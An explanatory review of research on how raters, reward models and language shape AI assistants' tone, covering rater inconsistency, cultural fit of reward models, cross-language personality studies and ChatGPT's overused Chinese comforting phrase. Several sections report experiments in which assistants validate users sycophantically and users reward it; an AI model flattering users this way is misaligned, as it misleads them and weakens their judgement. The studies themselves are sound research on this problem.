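Inconsistent ratings do more damage when they lean in one direction, because the errors don't cancel out. Ghafouri and colleagues found such a lean in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. The less consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

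These were judgements of harm, and no one has shown that removing inconsistent raters would change an assistant's warmth in the same way. But removing unreliable raters is normal quality control, and here it changed the standard for judging harm. The change probably didn't come from excluding one kind of person, because the raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency.

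### Whose opinions the rewards fit

If reward models matched some groups' views much better than others', that would be a clue to whose standard they reflect. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with the answers 60 groups of Americans gave to 493 opinion questions, and with the participants in PRISM.

For each question, Elle turned the rewards for the possible answers into percentages, as if the reward model were a population taking the survey. The fit between these percentages and a real group's answers is scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. The fit varied more between reward models than between groups. For PRISM participants as a whole, it ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 depending on the model.

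A high score in that range may reflect a reward model's weak preferences rather than a close match with the population's views. A model whose scores barely differ will spread its percentages almost evenly, and an even spread is never very far from the views of a divided population.

The ranking of groups is more informative, because it was similar across reward models, with an average correlation of 0.67. On the American questions, the models best matched the opinions of people from the South with less formal education. But those opinions were about politics, science and relationships, and people who agree on these topics may still differ in how they feel about being told "Great work!"

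### People like being told they are right

The clearest experiments on what users reward concern validation. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 2,405 people in the United States across three experiments. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which online commenters had judged them wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the commenters. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either supported them or didn't.

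People rated the validating replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to come back for similar advice. They were also more convinced they had been right and less willing to apologise. Training on ratings like these will produce an assistant that takes the user's side.

In one experiment with 804 Americans, Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone. Some replies were warm and sounded human, while others were neutral and machine-like. Participants favored replies that agreed with them, but tone by itself had no significant effect on how they rated the quality of the reply, how much they trusted the model or whether they would return. If that result holds up, it counts against the common idea that assistants are warm because American raters like warmth.

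But the other replies in that comparison disapproved of what the participant had done, so some of the preference could simply be a dislike of being told off. One study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) included a neutral assistant alongside a sycophantic and a challenging one. After short conversations with all three, 500 people chose which to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who picked it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

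These preferences are stronger than the slight lean towards agreement in the rating datasets, probably because of the subject. People care much more about being in the right in a quarrel with a friend than about most things they ask an assistant. The strongest lean in Chatbot Arena was also on moral and interpersonal claims, so much of the pressure towards validation may come from a small part of the data.

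Cheng and colleagues warn that their results probably reflect American norms and may not apply elsewhere. No equivalent experiment seems to exist from Japan, Nigeria or Indonesia. The closest is Community Alignment, whose raters, including some in Brazil and India, leaned towards agreement by only 1.5 points. But that figure pools five countries and mostly covers other subjects, so it can't show that Indians or Brazilians enjoy validation less than Americans do.

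It is also unclear what such an experiment would find. Japanese norms of modesty mainly govern what people say about themselves, so a Japanese user might not mind hearing that the quarrel was the other person's fault.

### Preferred tone in different countries

There is little evidence on which tone people in different countries prefer in an assistant. Most cross-country work on ratings is about values or opinions, and studies of tone usually cover only one culture. *Mind the Style* (2026) found benefits from a friendly chatbot but left cultural differences for later work.

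PRISM hints that raters' preferences vary by region. Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa, and PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans. But these models differ in much besides tone, and people in different regions asked about different things, so the shifts may not reflect different tastes in tone. Kirk and colleagues also found that rankings based on only 100 people were very noisy.

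They did test some features of style directly across the whole sample. Answers scored higher if they were longer or ended with a question, such as an offer to say more. They scored lower if they included phrases like "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", and lower still if they refused. Together, the features explained only 6% of the variation in scores. What an answer said and who was rating it presumably mattered far more, although the features were crude and the models were told to keep every answer under about 50 words.

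The best evidence comes from Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, who had 3,500 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o in their own languages. Their main experiment covered Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States, with 400 people in each. The researchers varied two things independently:

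- **Sociability.** One version was warm and empathetic, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The other was factual and stuck to the task.
- **Presentation.** One version had a human name and icon, an informal tone with emojis, and uneven response times. The other had a robot icon and a steady, neutral delivery.

When both were increased, people in Brazil, Germany and the United States found the chatbot significantly more humanlike, but people in Egypt, India and Japan did not. The effects on engagement and trust also varied, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that a design that builds trust in one country may reduce it in another. They measured trust partly with a game played for money, which is better than relying on what people say about themselves.

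This is evidence that the same warm manner works differently in different places, but it doesn't measure taste, because someone can enjoy a friendly chatbot and still not trust it with money. Each country also had only about 100 people per version, and the researchers describe their country results for humanlikeness as exploratory. *CompanionSim*, by contrast, found no significant difference between countries in people's reactions.

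Views of chatbots also differ within the West and within the East. In a smaller first study, participants in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil found the same chatbot clearly more humanlike than those in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea did. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026), a survey about using AI for emotional support, found that people in Britain and the United States were much more positive than people in Germany, France, Spain and Italy, and that the Dutch were the least positive. A developer that hired only Western raters would therefore still have to choose which countries to hire from.

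## Whether the manner changes with the language

The same assistant talks to people in Seoul, São Paulo and Cairo, usually in their own languages. If its manner changed to suit each of them, it would matter less whose idea of a good impression it had learned in training. There are three simple possibilities. The manner could follow the language, so that any model comes across as more Chinese when it writes in Chinese. It could follow the developer's country, so that a Chinese company's model comes across as Chinese even in English. Or it could be the same whatever the language or developer.

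One way to find out is to give an American model and a Chinese model the same task in English and in Chinese. Each of the four scores is then a sum:

score = overall average + developer effect + language effect + remainder

If the manner follows the language, the language effect will be large and the developer effect small. If it follows the developer's country, the reverse will hold. If it never changes, both will be close to zero. The remainder is large when one model's manner changes with the language much more than the other's.

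Even a large change in a model's manner between languages doesn't show that each language brings its culture with it. Models have read far more English than any other language, and that alone, rather than American manners, may make their English answers longer or more confident. The model's scores also have to differ in the same direction as the speakers of the two languages do. GPT-4o understood taarof much better in Persian, which shows that language can bring out what a model knows about manners, but in that test it was playing a guest or a passenger, not speaking as itself.

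### GPT and ERNIE in English and Chinese

Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Zhang made the best-known case for a language effect in 2025. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* reports that they asked OpenAI's GPT and ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, the same questions in English and Chinese. Some questions were about putting oneself or one's group first. For these, the models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group" and picked overlapping circles to represent relationships with family or colleagues. Others were about thinking style, such as whether someone's behaviour came from their personality or situation.

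Both models gave more weight to the group and to context in Chinese, and more to the individual and to formal logic in English. The effect also appeared in a practical task, when GPT advised an insurer on a slogan. It favoured "Your future, your peace of mind" in English and the version about "your family's future" in Chinese.

Both models moved in the direction in which Americans and Chinese people are supposed to differ, as expected if answers follow the language. But the study measured values and reasoning, not manner, and a model could recommend the family slogan in the same cheerful voice.

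In *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, Sun and Wang (2025) doubted even the finding about values. They objected that Lu and colleagues had tested only two models, with four to 12 questions per task, and had not released the questions. So they wrote their own questions, 30 or 60 per experiment, and gave them to eight models, including GPT-4.1, ERNIE 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3. None of their four main experiments showed an overall effect of language.

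Individual models reacted to the language in seven of the 32 combinations of model and experiment. Chance alone would produce one or two at the usual 5% threshold. The results therefore fit a patchy language effect better than no effect, although Sun and Wang are right that no model behaved consistently across tasks.

Sun and Wang's replication also differed from the original in ways that could hide an effect. They made the models give a reason for each answer, which may have led to more deliberate ratings. In the experiment on explaining behaviour, they told the models to answer as an average Chinese person in both languages, which could supply the culture that the Chinese prompt was meant to bring out. Three models still reacted to the language in that experiment, more than in any other. Sun and Wang sent their criticisms to *Nature Human Behaviour*, which had published the original. They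 report that the journal didn't think the criticisms challenged the original study's conclusions enough.

Part of the disagreement may come from how sensitive models are to small changes in a prompt. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites *Randomness, not representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) for the claim that prompt formatting can shift models' answers by more than human cultures differ. A Chinese question and its English translation differ in much more than format, so some gap between the two answers is to be expected whatever the model has learned about culture. A convincing study would word each question in several ways in each language and check that switching language changes the answers more than rewording does.

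### Ideal emotions and smiles

Hu and colleagues tested GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 on eight tasks, four about thinking and four about emotion. They ran each task 100 times per model in both English and Chinese. For the two drawing tasks, they used image generators from the same companies instead of the chat models.

The task closest to manner uses the ideal affect questionnaire. The prompt asked the model to imagine being a person and to rate how often it would ideally feel each of 39 emotions, with 5 as the top rating:

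| | Excitement and similar feelings | Calm and similar feelings |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 in Chinese | 4.36 | 4.83 |
| ERNIE 4.5 in English | 4.93 | 5.00 |
| GPT-4o in Chinese | 3.89 | 4.61 |
| GPT-4o in English | 4.11 | 4.87 |

Ratings for excitement averaged 4.32 overall. ERNIE's were 0.32 higher on average and GPT-4o's 0.32 lower, while the language raised or lowered ratings by 0.20, leaving a remainder of 0.09. The developer therefore made more difference than the language, but the Chinese model, ERNIE, gave excitement the higher ratings, the opposite of the expected cultural difference.

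Hu and colleagues conclude that models have neither their developer's culture nor the culture of the language. They argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback has given models a "service persona" that rates everything pleasant as highly as possible and hides any cultural differences. Their main evidence is ERNIE's rating for calm in English, which was 5.00 in all 100 runs.

That is only one of the eight averages in the table, and their other results don't look very uniform. In Chinese, GPT-4o rated excitement more than a point below the maximum. Ten of the study's 12 emotion measures differed significantly between English and Chinese prompts. When Hu and colleagues asked "What is your ideal state?", GPT-4o used an average of 0.06 excited words and 0.71 calm words per answer, while ERNIE used 1.88 and 4.02. If there is a service persona, GPT-4o showed little of it in those answers.

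Whether the language effects look cultural depends on which human study they are compared with. English prompts raised the ratings for both excitement and calm. Hu and colleagues count the rise in calm as a contradiction, because the 2006 study by Tsai and colleagues found that Hong Kong Chinese valued calm more. But in the much larger 2025 review, European Americans valued both slightly more than East Asians did, matching the direction of both shifts.

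A general tendency to give higher ratings in English would produce the same result, though. Subtracting the excitement rating from the calm rating removes that tendency. In GPT-4o, excitement was 0.72 points below calm in Chinese and 0.76 below it in English, so the gap hardly changed. In ERNIE, the gap shrank from 0.47 in Chinese to 0.07 in English, but calm had reached the top of the scale, which would shrink the gap by itself. These results leave little difference for culture to explain.

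In the smile task, the models saw two faces with smiles of different sizes and chose which they would rather be. They picked the bigger smile 73% of the time in English and 65% in Chinese, which matches the human difference between Americans and East Asians. But ERNIE, a Chinese model, picked it 78% of the time and GPT-4o, an American one, only 60%, which is the reverse of the human difference. GPT-4o also picked the bigger smile as the calmer face 46% of the time, compared with 1% for ERNIE. The two models evidently read the faces differently, so the gap between them may have little to do with ideals.

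The developer's country predicted the results best in the drawings. When asked to draw a success, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 produced 113 excited scenes and two calm ones in 200 attempts, while Baidu's generator produced 79 excited scenes and 41 calm ones. The thinking tasks mostly contradicted that pattern. Given a seagull, the sky and a dog, East Asians tend to pair the seagull with the sky and Americans tend to pair it with the dog, but GPT-4o chose the East Asian pairing more often than Baidu's ERNIE did.

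None of this shows what preference training did, because Hu and colleagues tested only finished models. Training on example answers could flatten a model's emotional range just as well, and it caused nearly all of the change in personality scores when Lee and colleagues compared training stages. Hu and colleagues also used only one wording for each task, so the 100 runs show that this wording reliably gets different answers in the two languages, but not that another wording would.

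### Studies closer to conversation

Five studies from 2026 use newer models or tasks closer to everyday use. Shao, Tao and colleagues gave models questionnaires in two languages (*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*). Nagao, Terao and colleagues had a judge model rate the traits that came across in dialogues (*Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*). Won and Hu (*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*) and Jeripity Venkata (*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*) both looked at advice on personal problems. Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad counted how often models agreed with an opinion (*Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*).

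| Study | Models | Languages | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Nine, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 | Chinese and English | Seven questionnaires | In Chinese, higher extraversion but lower agreeableness, emotional stability and openness |
| Nagao and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | English and Japanese | Big Five traits in dialogues, rated by a model | Small differences in most conditions |
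| Won and Hu | Eight, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | English and 12 others | Action chosen for 600 personal problems | Confrontation chosen 34.1% of the time in English and 28.8% in the other languages |
| Jeripity Venkata | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | English and the languages of eight other countries | How individualist the advice is, from 1 to 5 | Native language lowered Claude's score by 0.14 and raised Gemini's by 0.14, with no significant change for GPT-5.4 |
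| Aldahlawi and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku | Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Portuguese and Spanish | Agreement with a friend's opinion | Agreement ranged from 2% to 45%, depending on model and language |

### Traits in questionnaires and dialogues

The shifts that Shao and colleagues found only partly match cultural differences in how people rate themselves. In the 56-nation study by Schmitt and colleagues, East Asians rated themselves unusually low on agreeableness, emotional stability and openness, and the models' scores on these traits also fell in Chinese. But East Asians rated themselves low on extraversion as well, while the models' extraversion scores rose in Chinese.

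Unanswered questions make all four shifts hard to interpret. Even after five attempts, models declined to answer or gave no usable answer for 17% of the questions in English and 9% in Chinese. For Kimi K2, the figures were 34% and 6%. About a quarter of the answers on extraversion and emotional stability were missing. Shao and colleagues averaged whatever answers remained, so the Chinese and English scores can be based on different questions.

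Suppose that in one language a model rates itself 4 for feeling comfortable around people and 2 for talking to a lot of people at parties, for an average of 3. If it gives the same answer to the first question in English but skips the second, perhaps because a chatbot doesn't go to parties, its English score is 4. The model then appears a full point more outgoing in English only because it skipped a question.

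The same study has better evidence that much of a model's profile stays the same across languages. A classifier trained to recognise the nine models from their English responses could identify them from their Chinese responses with up to 78% accuracy. Training on Chinese and testing on English gave up to 73%, and random guessing would give 11%. Switching language did change the profiles, but usually not enough to make one model look like another.

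The developer's country did not predict these profiles well. Some Chinese and American models resembled each other more than models from the same country did. The two Claude models had nearly identical profiles, while two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash had very different ones. The comparison included only three Chinese models, so it can't rule out a national difference. Hu and colleagues cite mixed earlier findings. Some studies found Chinese models more collectivist than American ones, while a 2025 study by Haslett and colleagues found that American values persisted in Chinese models.

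Because questionnaires don't show how a model talks, Nagao and colleagues had GPT-5.2 hold 1,080 ten-turn dialogues with a second copy of itself in English and another 1,080 in Japanese. The dialogues covered 54 combinations of assigned personality, role (chat partner, salesperson or customer) and style (emotional, rational or unspecified). Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated each Big Five trait from 1 to 5.

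To compare the languages, they took the difference between the average English and Japanese scores in each combination and calculated the typical size of those differences:

typical difference = √(average of (English score − Japanese score)²)

They also had a second model, o3-mini, rate the English dialogues, which gives a useful yardstick. The last column shows how much the scores changed when the judge changed and the dialogues stayed the same:

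| Trait | English compared with Japanese | One judge compared with the other |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Agreeableness | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Neuroticism | 0.50 | 0.28 |

For all five traits except neuroticism, switching from English to Japanese made no more difference than switching judges. When the prompt asked for an emotional style in casual chat, GPT-5.2 came across as clearly more neurotic in English than in Japanese, which was one of the largest gaps.

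This is the best evidence among these studies that a model's manner stays much the same in another language, but most of the dialogues don't show the default manner, because only one of the 54 combinations left the personality, role and style open. A single model also judged both languages using English instructions. A Japanese reader might notice a misplaced honorific or an immodest remark that doesn't change an agreeableness score.

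### Advice in the user's language

Won and Hu took 600 questions from an English-language advice forum and translated them into 12 languages. In one test, the models chose between confronting the other person, stepping back, and a softer approach such as seeking mediation or a compromise. The models chose confrontation less often outside English, and the softer approach made up almost all of the difference, rising from 52.0% to 57.6%.

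Another test used a common shortcut, in which the model answers in English while posing as a native speaker of the other language. Confrontation fell only to 32.3%, a drop about a third as large as the one from using the language itself. One user asked about a boyfriend who answers every complaint with "I didn't mean to", and GPT-5.5 suggested what to say to him. When it answered in Korean, its suggestion included "I hope you won't hear my feedback as an attack". When it answered in English while posing as a native Korean speaker, its suggestion included "I need you to acknowledge that instead of defending yourself".

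Across all the languages, a model told to be a speaker's nationality, such as Korean, used more friendly and positive words than one writing in the language, but gave advice that was less concrete and less attentive to the other person's feelings.

The 28.8% is an average that includes German, Dutch, Swedish and Spanish as well as East Asian languages, so the preference for avoiding open conflict may not come from East Asian manners, though it resembles them. English may be the exception, or the translated questions may have sounded milder than the originals. Won and Hu found that the contrast between posing and writing in the language held up on the best-translated questions, but that doesn't show whether translation affected the comparison with English. They say their results describe models, not the people who speak these languages.

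Jeripity Venkata separated the effect of the prompt's language from that of the user's stated nationality. He gave three models ten dilemmas, on subjects such as arranged marriage and defying one's parents, and added a sentence like "I am from India". Comparing the Hindi and English versions of such a prompt shows the effect of language when the country stays the same.

Claude's advice became slightly less individualist in the native language, and Gemini's became slightly more individualist. The average change across the three models is only 0.03 points, so a study that pooled them would find no effect, which may partly explain why Sun and Wang found none overall. But with three models tested, neither result (p = 0.017 and p = 0.034) comfortably rules out chance.

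Stating the user's country seemed to change the advice more than switching language did. It made the advice less individualist in all three models, although the baseline was only ten English answers per model. Two people writing in English from Lagos and London may get different advice if they say where they live. These results concern what the models recommend, not how warmly they recommend it, since a model can sound equally warm whether it advises someone to obey their parents or ignore them.

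### Agreement in six languages

Aldahlawi and colleagues used 353 opinions from tweets about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism. Each prompt said that a friend of the user held the opinion and asked for the model's stance. These are the shares of replies that agreed:

| Language | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 21% | 45% | 36% |
| Chinese | 8% | 18% | 43% |
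| English | 3% | 18% | 11% |
| French | 12% | 18% | 43% |
| Portuguese | 6% | 10% | 2% |
| Spanish | 4% | 25% | 35% |

The differences between languages are large, but they don't seem to be cultural. Spanish and Portuguese speakers' manners hardly differ enough to explain why Gemini agreed 35% of the time in one language and 2% in the other. The difference between Arabic and English is more consistent, since all three models agreed more in Arabic. But Claude also disagreed with more of the opinions in Arabic (27%, against 4% in English), so its greater agreement there was part of a greater tendency to take sides, not just to please.

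Aldahlawi and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to reduce sycophancy have worked better in English than in other languages. That is plausible, but their test doesn't really measure sycophancy. The opinion in the test is a friend's, so the user has less at stake, and a model that agrees with it might have given the same opinion anyway. A better test would present each opinion and its opposite, because only a sycophantic model would agree with both. The three models they tested also date from 2024.

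### "I will catch you steadily"

The same manner can make different impressions in different languages. In May 2026, Zeyi Yang reported in Wired that ChatGPT kept telling Chinese speakers 我会稳稳地接住你, or "I will catch you steadily" (*ChatGPT Has ‘Goblin’ Mania in the US*). The sentence offers emotional support, but Chinese speakers find it irritating, according to Wilkins in *ChatGPT Is Saying VWeird Things in Chinese*.

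ChatGPT's line "I will catch you" became a joke on the Chinese internet, where one image showed ChatGPT as an inflatable airbag waiting for people to fall. According to Index.vn's *chatgpts i will catch you line unsettles millions of chinese users*, a 20-year-old programmer named Zeng Fanyu asked ChatGPT to write code for an April Fools' project mocking the line, and ChatGPT used the same line in its reply.

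One explanation is translation. "I've got you" is short and natural in English, but the Chinese version is longer and sounds odd. Chinese linguists have noticed other English habits in ChatGPT's Chinese, such as too many prepositions. If this explanation is right, ChatGPT comforts people in Chinese the way an English speaker would in English.

In Yang's report, Max Spero, who runs the AI-writing detection company Pangram, instead blames "mode collapse", in which feedback during training makes a model overuse a few phrases. Raters and reward models score one reply at a time, so they reward a comforting sentence even if the model has already used it in a hundred other replies.

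The tuning formula shows how strong this could be. Suppose the starting model uses the sentence in one reply out of 1,000, and raters prefer replies with it by 3 to 1. With β = 3, training multiplies the odds of the sentence appearing by 27, so it appears in about one reply out of 38.

In Wilkins's version, raters unknowingly favour familiar wording over foreign-sounding wording. That explanation fits this sentence badly if Chinese speakers did the rating, since part of the complaint is that it sounds foreign. Yang himself suspects a mixture of awkward translation and models' tendency to flatter users.

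Translation and mode collapse are compatible explanations, because translation would explain where the sentence came from and mode collapse would explain why it is so common. But a phrase doesn't need an English origin to become a habit. Wilkins mentions that ChatGPT also tells Chinese users 砍一刀, roughly "slash the price". The phrase comes from advertising for the Chinese shopping platform Pinduoduo, and it annoys people too.

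Chinese users have also reported the catching sentence from Claude and DeepSeek. Yang suggests that the companies may have trained on the same material or on one another's output. If DeepSeek has picked it up, having a Chinese developer didn't keep the model from learning a phrase that sounds strange in Chinese. These reports are social media posts, however, and nobody has published counts. OpenAI used its training records to trace the goblins, but its known response to this sentence is a joke, a sample image released in April that shows a researcher looking disappointed that the model had learned it.

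In *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed research and public complaints about such habits in English and Chinese up to October 2026. They found few comparable measurements for the newest models and made none of their own, but they proposed two measures of a tic. The first is the share of replies that contain the phrase, and the second is the share that contain it where it doesn't suit the situation. If 80 of 1,000 replies promise to catch the user, and 15 of those 80 users were in real distress and might have welcomed it, the two measures are 8% and 6.5%.

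Wu and colleagues recommend that raters who know both the language and the task judge which uses are suitable. They also warn that lists of telltale English words work poorly in Chinese, and that prompts in two languages should match in purpose as well as in literal wording.

The most useful comparison would be between how often ChatGPT writes the catching sentence in Chinese and how often it writes "I've got you" to English speakers in similar trouble. If the rates are about the same, ChatGPT is offering the same comfort in both languages, and only users' reactions differ. If the Chinese rate is much higher, something in the training on Chinese conversations must have raised it.

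## Adapting the manner to different publics

Chinese users are annoyed when ChatGPT keeps promising to "catch" them, but nobody has measured what harm this does. Most mismatches between an assistant's manner and a user's expectations are still only presumed to be harmful. The best measurements of such harm come from an experiment on writing suggestions.

### What a mismatch costs

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short pieces in English. Three were about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some participants wrote alone, while others saw GPT-4o's suggestions for the next few words as they typed. For Indian participants, the first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi,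 the first festival was always Christmas, and the first public figure was never the one they wrote about.

The suggestions cut writing time by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans, a difference small enough to be chance. But Indians accepted more of the suggestions they saw (25%, against 19%), and each accepted suggestion raised their writing speed less than it did for Americans. The researchers' claim that Americans gained more depends on this speed gain per suggestion. They also report that Indians edited suggestions in more of their tasks (63.5%, against 59.4%), but they tested that gap by resampling the same essays 100 times and treating each resample as new data. With so few writers, a four-point gap could easily be chance.

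The evidence that the suggestions changed people's style is stronger. The similarity between Indian and American pieces in meaning and wording rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The suggestions moved Indian writing 0.22 standard deviations closer to unassisted American writing, but moved American writing only 0.12 closer to unassisted Indian writing.

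The leave email is the task closest to manner, because it involves being polite to a superior. A classifier could tell whether an Indian or an American had written it 82.9% of the time without suggestions, but only 60% with them. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right about 55% of the time. Better grammar probably doesn't explain the drop, since suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

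One Indian who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who wrote with suggestions, called it a time for "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", a phrase that could describe almost any festival.

The experiment measured a loss of distinctive style, but it didn't show that the loss hurt anyone. Nobody asked Indian managers which emails they would rather receive, and an Indian writing to an American client may want to sound American. The taarof study also didn't measure whether the models' mistakes harmed Iranian users.

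### Telling the model which country to imitate

The cheapest remedy is a sentence in the prompt. In August 2023, Niszczota, Janczak and Misiak (2025), in *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality*, told GPT-4 to play an adult from the United States or South Korea and gave it a ten-question Big Five test 1,000 times in each role and language. The table sets the English-speaking American and the Korean-speaking Korean beside published averages for people. Each score adds up two ratings from 1 to 7:

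| Trait | Americans | GPT-4 as an American | South Koreans | GPT-4 as a South Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 8.88 | 10.04 | 8.47 | 9.60 |
| Agreeableness | 10.46 | 11.99 | 9.50 | 11.25 |
| Conscientiousness | 10.80 | 12.57 | 9.42 | 11.57 |
| Emotional stability | 9.66 | 10.10 | 8.36 | 9.56 |
| Openness | 10.76 | 11.43 | 8.46 | 10.71 |

When GPT-4 played Koreans, it scored lower on all five personality traits than when it played Americans, just as real Koreans score lower than real Americans. But both portrayals were too flattering, and even the simulated Koreans were more outgoing, agreeable and conscientious than the average real American. Scores also varied too little within each group. The simulated Americans' extraversion scores had a standard deviation of 0.99, compared with 2.90 among real people, even though the researchers had chosen the setting that makes answers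 vary most.

GPT-4 evidently had some information about how Koreans describe themselves, but GPT-4o's results on taarof showed that a model can have information about a norm without following it by default. Niszczota and colleagues changed only how GPT-4 filled in a questionnaire while playing someone else, so their study doesn't show how it would treat a Korean user.

*Can LLMs Express Personality Across Cultures?* (Dey, Khanter and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to everyday behaviour. Its test, CulturalPersonas, has 3,000 questions about social situations in Brazil, India, Japan, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and the United States. GPT-4o wrote the situations based on academic articles, and two people from each country checked a sample. Three small models then answered as someone born and raised in the relevant country, using a prompt that stated two of that country's norms.

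Dey and colleagues compared the models' trait scores with those of real people by measuring how far, on average, the scores would have to move to match. If half the people in a country score 3 and half score 5, a model that always scores 4 has the right average but is still 1 point away. When the researchers removed the country and the norms from the prompt, this distance grew by 31.2% for Brazil.

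The wording of the answers changed too. When asked for feedback on a colleague's presentation, a model without the cultural prompt said that one section "should not be here". With a prompt about Japan and group harmony, it thanked the colleague, offered some feedback and added, "We can discuss privately." The model's manner did change, but to that of an imaginary Japanese employee. In another scene, GPT-4o-mini apologised to a colleague by saying it would "bow deeply". Dey and colleagues count this as culturally appropriate, but an assistant cannot bow, and a Japanese user might find the phrase a cliché.

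Self-descriptions are also a strange target for an assistant. Dey and colleagues matched models to how people in each country describe themselves, and Japanese people describe themselves as unusually anxious and disorganised. Few Japanese users would want an assistant like that. A developer would need to know which traits people in Japan like in others, and the study's human data don't cover that. The Saudi sample is also small, at 98 people.

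### Training on local preferences

A prompt can only bring out what a model has already learned. Training can add more, as Llama 3's large gains on taarof showed, but most countries have few raters. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) devised SCPO, a method for getting more out of small national samples. They used PRISM's ratings to build a separate reward model for each of seven countries: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada.

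The method starts from a "global" reward model, trained on general preference data, and uses it to sort a country's choices. Pairs on which the global model clearly agrees with the local rater are dropped from the training set, because they teach nothing local. The rest receive weights. Write d for the number of points by which the global model prefers the answer that the local rater rejected, and T for a setting close to 1:

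weight = exp(−d / T)

With T = 1, a half-point disagreement with the global model gives a pair a weight of 0.61, and a three-point disagreement gives it 0.05. Oh and colleagues reason that a small disagreement probably reflects a real difference in taste, while a large one is more likely to be a mistake or an extreme opinion.

This protects the reward model from odd ratings, but it also limits how far the model can follow a country's taste when it differs from the global one. If raters somewhere intensely disliked compliments that the global model strongly rewards, SCPO would discount the choices that reflect that dislike. The weights apply to pairs of answers, not groups of people, so they give no special protection to minorities within a country.

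The researchers tested how often each reward model predicted the choices of other raters from the same country, where guessing would be right half the time. These are averages over the seven countries for two different starting models:

| Method | OpenAssistant | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Global model, no local training | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| Ordinary training on all local choices | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| SCPO, weighting only | 61.1% | 63.0% |
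| SCPO, sorting and weighting, tuned | 63.4% | 61.8% |

With OpenAssistant, most of the gain came from using local choices at all, and SCPO added 1.3 points. With the newer Tülu 3, the best version of SCPO beat ordinary training by less than 0.2 points. SCPO did much better at matching national opinion surveys, where the fit rose from 0.83 to 0.90, but that test covered only four countries, chosen partly because SCPO had already done well there.

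Oh and colleagues trained reward models but did not use them to train an assistant, so their work did not change any assistant's manner. SCPO might affect manner if a developer trained an assistant with these reward models, because the pairs it emphasises often differ in tone, style or depth of explanation. However, all the ratings were in English, even those from Chile and Mexico.

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) addressed the shortage of raters by using a survey of values in 92 countries. The study selected 100 people from each of 20 countries, balanced by age, sex and education. Language models turned each person's survey answers into realistic requests, each with one reply that fitted the person's values and one that didn't. This produced about 500,000 comparisons without anyone rating a reply.

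The researchers then trained separate copies of Llama 3.1 8B for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, and gave them dilemmas such as whether to share bonuses equally or by merit. A judge model scored the answers on nine cultural dimensions, and the researchers compared these scores with each country's scores in an older study of managers. Training reduced the average error by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). Telling the original model where the user came from, without training it, reduced the error by 1.4% to 6.3%, a reduction that could be due to chance.

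In a blind comparison, 104 evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan also judged the trained model's answer more typical of their country's values about 66% of the time, although the result for Brazil alone (58%) wasn't significant. They saw only the dilemmas on which the two models differed most, so the advantage is probably smaller on ordinary requests.

PLURAL changed the values in the models' advice, but there is little reason to think it changed their manner. Preference training learns from the contrast between preferred and rejected replies, and the same language models wrote both, so the two were probably about equally warm. Even in their values, the Indian, Brazilian and Japanese versions were far more alike than the countries are, because the adapted models kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries' profiles.

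### Adapting to one person

A developer can avoid deciding what Brazilians like by learning from each Brazilian separately. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested this with 530 people from 52 countries who had rated answers for PRISM two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- a generic Llama model;
- the same model after preference training on everyone's PRISM ratings;
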